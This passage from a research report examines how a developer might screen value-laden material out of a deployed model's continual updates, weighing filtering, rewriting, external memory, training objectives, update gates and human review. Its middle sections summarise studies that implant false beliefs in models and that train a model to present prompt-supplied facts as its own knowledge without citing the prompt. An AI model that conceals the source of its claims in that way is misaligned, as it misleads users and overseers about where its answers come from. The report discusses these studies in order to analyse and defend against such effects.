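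Filters for toxic language offer a closer comparison, because insults express attitudes and can appear in text on any subject. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on different selections of text. For one set of models, they removed every document that scored above a threshold on Perspective, a tool trained to recognise insults, threats, profanity and attacks on people's identity. For another, they removed text that a second classifier rated as low in quality because it was unlike reference text such as Wikipedia and books. They then fine-tuned each model and compared it with a model trained on unfiltered text on a range of question-answering tasks.

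| Filter | Share of training data kept | Average change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 95% | −0.7 |
| Toxicity | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity | 61% | −2.7 |
| Quality | 91% | +2.5 |
| Quality | 73% | +1.2 |
| Quality | 46% | +0.7 |

Scores fell further as the toxicity filters removed more text, although Longpre and colleagues warn that having less text may explain some of the decline. Results from the quality filters suggest that what is removed matters more than how much. One of these filters removed over half of the data and scores still rose slightly. In a separate test on another text collection, removing only the books, 7 per cent of the data, lowered scores by 2.7, as much as the strictest toxicity filter did by removing 39 per cent. Books were among the best-written material in that collection and also the most profane. A values screen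 could similarly remove useful histories, memoirs and essays, because good writing about people usually includes judgments of them.

Models trained on the most heavily filtered text were the worst at recognising toxic language, and models trained on data with only the least toxic documents removed were the best. A model that stops learning from opinionated text might likewise become worse at noticing a slant, which would matter if its developer also uses it to judge update candidates.

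The classifier used for quality filtering gave low ratings to biomedical papers, academic writing and code. Longpre and colleagues caution that a filter that keeps only text resembling a reference collection may remove useful specialist material. A screen that learned to recognise facts from encyclopaedia articles could reject a nurse's handover note or a mechanic's fault report because it is written in a different style.

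Losses may also fall unevenly across groups of people. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines C4, a widely used collection of web text whose creators excluded any page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. The list was first developed to prevent embarrassing autocompletions in a search engine. It includes "sex", so it would exclude a page explaining the law on sex discrimination. The study tests whether the list disproportionately excluded pages that mention minority identities or use non-white dialects of English. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites two studies which found that removing toxic text from training data marginalises dialects and mentions of minority identities.

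If a values screen's classifier was trained on text that mentions a group mostly in heated arguments, it may flag plain reports about that group, and the deployed model would then learn less about that group than about other people. The overall false-positive rate would not reveal this, so a developer would need to calculate the rate separately for each group.

### What a model loses when a fact stays out of its weights

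Blocking a fact loses only what the model would have gained by training on it, which can be surprisingly little. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) invented facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 20 of them one at a time, so each update changed weights that earlier updates had already changed. After the last update, they asked new questions about the first 19 facts.

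After training that repeated a single statement of each fact, the model answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly. After training on 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46 per cent correctly. The original model did far better with the fact in its prompt, answering 91 per cent of questions acceptably under lenient marking, compared with 4 per cent without the fact. On harder questions that required it to apply an invented fact or combine it with other knowledge, it got 83 per cent right under strict marking.

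The 20 varied updates also lowered the model's average on a small set of mathematics, general-knowledge and formatting questions from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent, and its score for using new facts supplied in the prompt from 83.3 to 73.9 per cent. In this experiment, a screen that blocked all 20 facts and left them in external memory would have produced a better model than one that admitted them.

The experiment was small and deliberately hard, since most of the invented facts contradicted what the model already knew. A developer who trained on thousands of facts together might lose much less. The experiment still shows that the number of blocked facts is a poor measure of lost knowledge when the model can look those facts up. Similarly, in the biology experiment, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about sensitive biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer.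 This was a weakness for their purpose, but it would reassure a developer who worries that a screen has blocked too much.

O'Neill and colleagues also found a problem that a count of blocked facts would not capture. Models trained on one repeated statement of a fact could often recite it but not use it. Their scores were 26 to 28 points higher when the marking accepted a restatement of the fact in place of a proper answer. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Models also retained earlier facts better when later updates used varied examples. After ten such updates, they answered 44 to 48 per cent of questions about an earlier fact, compared with 8 to 9 per cent after ten updates that repeated single statements.

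A facts-only screen is likely to remove varied examples. A new tax rule might reach a model as one official sentence and 20 articles that explain whom it affects, how it differs from the old rule and why some people object. If the screen admits the sentence and rejects the articles, the model has trained on something closer to a repeated statement than to varied examples. It may then be able to quote the rule but not work out what a particular taxpayer owes.

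Some knowledge can't be looked up because no single document contains it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests this with companies' annual reports. A model trained year by year on reports from 2015 to 2020 to predict, from a report's text, whether the company's share price would rise in the next 30 days. Each report gives very little evidence of this, so the model has to combine weak signals from hundreds of them. Two methods that revised the model's written instructions instead of its weights got worse at predicting later years. A method that changed the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version reached about 62 per cent, up from about 50 per cent before training. The test set had only 50 reports from each year, so chance could account for part of that gap.

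According to the study, part of the useful signal is in how companies write about risk, growth and investment plans. A sentence such as "We remain confident in our strategy" is management opinion, and most screens for subjective wording would drop it. A screen could remove that part of the signal and let through only the accounting figures. Storing the rejected sentences in external memory would not help a model that has to detect a pattern across thousands of them.

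A model can learn skills through its weights or through written instructions. In the same study, an eight-billion-weight model that had never completed a three-step task in a simulated email program completed 40 per cent of them after fine-tuning on successful records from a stronger model. A larger model improved from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent using a written playbook of lessons, with no change to its weights. Gains from written instructions can also be lost. One method that rewrote the instructions improved greatly on financial questions, then fell almost back to its starting level after moving on to biology.

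The study also includes something close to a facts-only screen. In a second version of their test on changing Wikipedia facts, the researchers kept only types of fact with one checkable answer and had a language model discard cosmetic edits. Two methods that had damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts in the first version no longer did so. But with most methods the model hardly learned the new facts, and even the best scores rose only from 0.17 before training to about 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers changed the questions and the scoring at the same time, so the cleaner material may not fully explain the reduced damage.

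Years of blocked news could have a more lasting effect. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022 and tested them on dated news, Twitter and science tasks. The models did worse as the gap between training text and test grew, and fine-tuning on material from the right period did not fully close the difference. Old pretraining text had a modest effect. A one-year gap in the fine-tuning material lowered performance about seven times as much as a one-year gap in the pretraining text. This makes recent updates more valuable, and they are the part of training that a screen on a deployed model controls.

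### An experiment that would measure the loss

A developer could use a few training runs to measure how much useful knowledge a screen would block from its own material. The developer would first collect a month of real material that might be used to update the model in one deployment, such as a hospital's documents, messages and task records. Before any screening, people would label each item as factual or value-laden and write questions that test what a reader could learn from it. Some questions should require applying a fact, because a model may be able to recite a rule and still misapply it.

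The developer would then run the screen and train four copies of the same model:

1. One copy trains on all the material.
2. One trains only on what the screen admits.
3. One trains on a random selection of the same size as the admitted material.
4. One trains only on the items that people labelled as factual, as if the screen were perfect.

The knowledge lost to the screen is the first copy's score minus the second's. The toxicity results leave open whether such a loss comes from which items the screen blocks or from having less text, and comparing the second copy with the third shows which it is. The fourth copy shows what the model loses even when the classifier makes no mistakes, because the definition itself excludes new laws and guidelines that the model needs.

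The developer should report scores for each subject separately. Reliably detecting a fall from 70 to 65 per cent on legal questions would take about 1,400 questions for each copy, or fewer if all the copies answer the same ones.[^] The developer should also retest the second copy on the same questions with the blocked items available in external memory. If that restores the score, the screen has mostly changed where the knowledge is stored. Any remaining gap is the benefit of having the knowledge in the weights.

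The untrained original should also answer the questions. If it does as well as the copy that trained on everything, the updates taught the model nothing, so the screen had no knowledge to block. The developer could then compare all five models on contested topics and tone to see how much stability the screen added in exchange for the knowledge it blocked.

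## What can be done with flagged material besides discarding it?

A developer can rewrite a flagged item, keep it in external memory, train on it with a method that limits side effects, test the finished update, or pass the item to a person. External memory is the best default for single facts and preferences, because people can still read and delete them there. Rewriting is easy to automate but protects less well. In the closest experiments, models absorbed plausible claims even from documents that opened with a warning that the claims were false.

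### Rewriting the item

A rewriting system either removes the judgement from a sentence or attributes it to someone. The nurse's message in the hospital batch, "The new visiting policy is callous", could become "A nurse complained about the new visiting policy", which removes the judgement, or "A nurse called the new visiting policy callous", which attributes it to the nurse.

Much of the research uses Wikipedia, whose editors must follow a policy on neutral point of view. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019) defined the task of neutralising a sentence as producing a more neutral version with otherwise similar meaning. Its corpus pairs sentences from before and after Wikipedia edits made for neutrality, so a model can learn to turn the first version into the second. The system suggests edits for a person to review.

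Large language models can attempt the same job from written instructions. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) includes a prompt that instructs the model to make minimal changes, use an impartial tone, and attribute each opinion to the people who hold it or, where appropriate, describe it as a widespread view. Describing an opinion as widespread is risky in a screen because the model may add a factual claim that nobody checked, for example by turning one nurse's remark into "Many staff consider the policy callous".

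The prompt in *Beyond Similarity* (2026) guards against this by forbidding new facts, sources and viewpoints. If a neutral version would need information that the sentence lacks, the model must copy the sentence unchanged. The one-sided treatment article in the hospital batch would therefore come back unchanged, because it doesn't mention the treatment's benefits. A screen would have to treat an unchanged sentence as a failed rewrite and hold it back.

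Neutral wording can also change a model. In Brazilek and Dunn's experiments, neutral passages weakened an existing stance. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that training on neutral text moved three models' choices towards positive beliefs by 13.9 to 24.4 points. The paper's main finding, stated in its title, is a further problem for rewriting. An editor who removes only judgements would leave "I cried when I read the new visiting policy" alone, because it states none, but training on such sentences may teach the model the judgement behind them.

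### Do models absorb claims that come with a warning?

Rewriting a judgement as an attributed report protects a model only if the model learns that somebody made the judgement without adopting it. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who wanted the opposite, a reliable way to make models accept false facts for use in safety tests. For each of 24 false facts, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as true. The facts ranged from plausible events to absurdities such as a new law of gravity. The researchers said a model "believed" a fact if it behaved as though the fact were true.

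The researchers then put a disclaimer at the top of every document. One version said that the document was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which parts were false. Both versions weakened the model's belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones. When the researchers asked the model whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were false, but it still learned their content.

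Belief was also about the same whether the documents cited real people and institutions, invented ones or none. This suggests that attributing a claim to a source, as in "the ethics board held that" or "a nurse said that", would do little to stop a model from absorbing it.

The experiment differs in two ways from the cases a values screen would handle. Its documents stated facts, and a model might treat a disclaimed judgement differently. They also repeated one claim many times. Belief typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, so a single attributed complaint would probably have no measurable effect. Thousands of attributed complaints about the same policy would be closer to what the experiment tested.

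Attribution has a small effect when the text is in a model's prompt. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) measured how far new information moved models' probability estimates. Introducing it with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" reduced the movement by 2.0 to 5.4 points in the three original set-ups. Estimates also moved the opposite way more often, for example in 22% of cases instead of 16% in one model. People sometimes say "someone said" to signal doubt, and the models may have learned this. Attributed criticism could therefore occasionally make a model more favourable to the thing criticised, though the study does not cover training.

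One kind of label did prevent learning. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats that each began with an instruction stating that a set of facts was false and that the model must pretend they were true. The trained model did not act on those facts when the instruction was absent. The researchers think the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction worked less well at the top of a document. A developer could try this with flagged conversations, for example by adding an instruction to answer as someone who finds the policy callous. The developer would first have to identify the stance in each conversation, which is the hard part of screening.

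### Keeping the item in external memory

The developer can store a flagged item as text, with its source and date, and have software add it to the prompt when it is relevant. The developer can also limit the item to certain users. Deleting it ends its influence unless the model has already passed it on.

While the note is in the prompt, it can influence a wide range of answers. Slocum and colleagues also tested false facts supplied only in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The model applied them in coding tasks and in estimates several steps removed from the facts, much as the fine-tuned models did. But it often abandoned them when a second model argued against them or when the researchers told it to reason from first principles. A model may likewise apply a stance in memory to many answers but abandon it when a user objects.

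An opinion that comes from a stored note is also easier to trace to its source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed false facts in a labelled field of Qwen3-8B's prompt. When the original model went along with a fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. However, the test counted mentions in the model's reasoning as well as in its final answer, and many products don't show users the full reasoning.

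Later training can remove a model's habit of naming the prompt as the source of a fact, so that it presents the fact as its own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned the model on documents that assumed a fact, each placed after a prompt containing that fact. They then put new facts in the prompt and measured the share of answers that used them without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, this share rose from 9 per cent to 65 per cent after training on 100 different facts, and to 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

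A developer could cause something similar by accident. If the assistant uses a stored note to answer a question and the developer later trains on that conversation, the model trains on a note paired with an answer that relies on it. The note's content could then enter the weights through the answer. A screen would therefore have to check the assistant's replies and hold back those that drew on flagged notes.

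### Changing the training method

Some training methods change a model's character less than others, even on identical material. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives, the formulas that training tries to minimise, while holding the data, model and other settings fixed. They trained on between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens of school mathematics problems, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity answers. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and they repeated parts of the work on four other open models with two to nine billion weights.

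The persona test used questions about the "Dark Triad" of personality traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The score is the average probability that the model gives the answer typical of someone with the trait. After a small amount of training, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems, all of which a screen would have admitted, made the model endorse these traits more often. A deployed model that trained on 200 documents a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would reach 800,000 tokens in four days.

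Two objectives showed no statistically significant drift at any amount:

- **KL regularisation** adds a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model.
- **ORPO** trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It rewards the model for making the preferred answer probable, as ordinary fine-tuning does, and also for making it more probable than the rejected one.

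In the paper's notation, the ORPO loss is:

loss = ordinary fine-tuning loss − λ × log σ(Δ)

Δ = log-probability of the preferred answer − log-probability of the rejected answer

σ converts Δ into a number between 0 and 1, and λ, which was 0.05, sets the weight of the comparison. If the two answers are equally probable, Δ is 0, σ(Δ) is 0.5 and −log σ(Δ) is 0.69. If Δ rises to 3, −log σ(Δ) falls to 0.05, so the comparison has less effect on training once the model clearly separates the answers.

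Another method, inoculation prompting, adds requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model links the behaviour to the request. It produced about as much drift as ordinary fine-tuning.

Stability came with smaller gains in ability. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the ORPO model solved 60.0 per cent of test problems, compared with 73.5 per cent for inoculation prompting. KL regularisation also brought smaller gains, and it left the model less safe than ordinary fine-tuning in one respect. Averaged over all amounts of mathematics training, attempts to trick the model into harmful answers succeeded 11.5 per cent of the time with KL regularisation and 8.5 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning.

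The Dark Triad is also a narrow measure of character. Scores for toxicity, truthfulness and gender bias stayed largely stable under most of the objectives, so the researchers consider the drift specific rather than a general decline. A model could pass these tests and still become more flattering or take a side on visiting hours.

For flagged material, the larger gap is that Vennemeyer and colleagues trained only on benign tasks. Their result concerns the side effects of that training, whereas a flagged item conveys a value directly. A penalty on every change doesn't distinguish a new refund period from a new attitude to customers, so one strong enough to block the attitude might also block the refund period. ORPO also needs a rejected answer for each preferred one, which news and guidelines don't supply.

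A more selective version applies the penalty only to unrelated text. Slocum and colleagues used this to stop a small model from bringing up its new fact in unrelated conversations. It worked with little loss of the fact, but only at a weight of 100 to 1,000, compared with 0.001 in Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments. The weights aren't directly comparable because the penalties apply to different text. A developer could apply the selective penalty to questions about contested topics, so that the model can learn the material while still answering those questions much as it did before, though neither study tested this.

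### Checking the finished update

A developer can also train first and then decide whether to keep the result. *STABLE* does this with updates in the form of small sets of added weights. Before merging an update into the model, it compares the model with and without the update on anchor questions, which come from earlier updates. The developer picks one of three measures:

- the fall in the share of anchor questions that the model answers correctly;
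- the loss of confidence, in bits per token, that the model shows in its own answers;
- the KL divergence between the two versions' word probabilities.

If the measure stays within a set budget, the system merges the update in full. Otherwise it looks for the largest scale, between 0.1 and 1, at which the update fits the budget, and merges the update at that scale. If no scale works, it rejects the update. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 anchor questions correctly and an update lowers this to 40. The fall of 10 points exceeds a budget of 7. At a scale of 0.6 the model might answer 44 correctly, a fall of 6, so the system could merge the update at that scale or slightly above.

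The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, with 12 runs of eight factual updates for each setting. The first update in each run had no anchor questions, which leaves 84 gate decisions per setting. The table shows these decisions, the average change in accuracy relative to the unedited model, and how far the final model had moved from it.

| Measure and budget | Merged in full | Weakened | Rejected | Average change in accuracy | Final KL divergence, bits per token |
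|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 7% | 43 | 41 | 0 | +5.0 points | 1.39 |
| Accuracy, 10% | 51 | 33 | 0 | +4.1 points | 1.46 |
| Confidence, 0.08 bits | 34 | 50 | 0 | +2.7 points | 1.35 |
| Confidence, 0.06 bits | 23 | 59 | 2 | +1.8 points | 1.84 |
| KL divergence, 0.7 bits | 60 | 15 | 9 | +1.9 points | 1.56 |
| KL divergence, 0.5 bits | 42 | 25 | 17 | −2.5 points | 1.46 |

Accuracy at each step varied widely between runs, so chance could explain some of the differences between settings. The tables also have no results for updates without a gate, so they can't show how much forgetting the gates prevented. Limiting each update did not limit the total change, which is a weakness over a long series of updates. In the last column, the final model was 1.56 bits from the original with a budget of 0.7 bits per update.

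None of the gates measures values. The accuracy gate uses factual anchor questions, so it would pass an update that made the model curt with patients but left those answers intact. The KL gate doesn't take into account what an update is about. A developer could replace the anchor questions with questions about contested topics and tone, and limit the share of answers that change sides. Such a gate would measure an effect label directly, but only for what its questions cover.

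Weakening an update would be less useful for controlling values than for preventing forgetting, because scaling it to half strength weakens the new fact along with the unwanted attitude. The gate also tests each update as a whole, so if one of its 500 items caused the problem, the developer must find that item or discard the other 499 along with it.

### Human review

A person can do what the automatic methods can't, such as asking the author of a message what it meant. The obstacle is time. The number of full-time reviewers a screen needs is:

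reviewers = items per day × flag rate × minutes per item ÷ 360

The 360 is the number of minutes a reviewer can read each day, assuming six hours of attentive reading. The reading times are also assumptions. The table uses 10,000 items a day and the rates from two earlier examples, one a stream with 30 per cent value-laden material and the other a stream with 1 per cent and a screen that raises fewer false alarms.

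| Stream | Items flagged per day | Reviewers at 1 minute each | Reviewers at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% value-laden | 3,800 (38%) | 11 | 32 |
| 1% value-laden | 575 (5.75%) | 2 | 5 |

Having a second person review each item would double these figures, and long documents would take more than three minutes. Machine-suggested rewrites might save time, but a tired reviewer may start to accept every suggestion. At three minutes each, the hospital's eight candidates a day would take 24 minutes to review, so a small organisation could read everything without a classifier.

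Reviewers would also make mistakes. Gailit and colleagues' annotators changed their labeling standard within four months, and a reviewer who reads items one at a time won't notice a slant that appears only across the whole batch. Reading some of the admitted material would help with both problems. In the first stream, about 600 of the 6,200 admitted items are value-laden, so a random sample of 100 would contain about ten. That would give the developer a rough estimate of how much value-laden material the screen misses. At one minute per item, reading the sample would take less than two hours.

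### Three items from the hospital

The note "Dr Rahman prefers blunt answers" belongs in external memory. It is already neutral, so rewriting would change nothing. If it is stored under the doctor's name, it affects only that doctor's conversations, and the doctor can ask the hospital to delete it.

Choosing between external memory and training is harder for the guideline that clinicians should offer a kidney test before starting a drug. External memory works if the software finds the guideline whenever it applies, which is likely when someone names the drug. If the hospital wants the assistant to raise the test in less obvious situations, such as planning a patient's appointments, it may prefer to train the assistant on the guideline and check the update. The check should confirm that answers about the kidney test change and that answers about other tests, and about patients who refuse treatment,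 stay the same.

A human reviewer can best handle the nurse's message, "The new visiting policy is callous". An automatic system can attribute the complaint or tone it down, but it can't recover what the policy does, while a reviewer can ask the nurse. If the nurse explains that visits now end at eight, even for the families of dying patients, the assistant can learn that rule, which anyone can check, without the word "callous". The reviewer should also ask the hospital why it set the limit, because the nurse chose which facts to mention.
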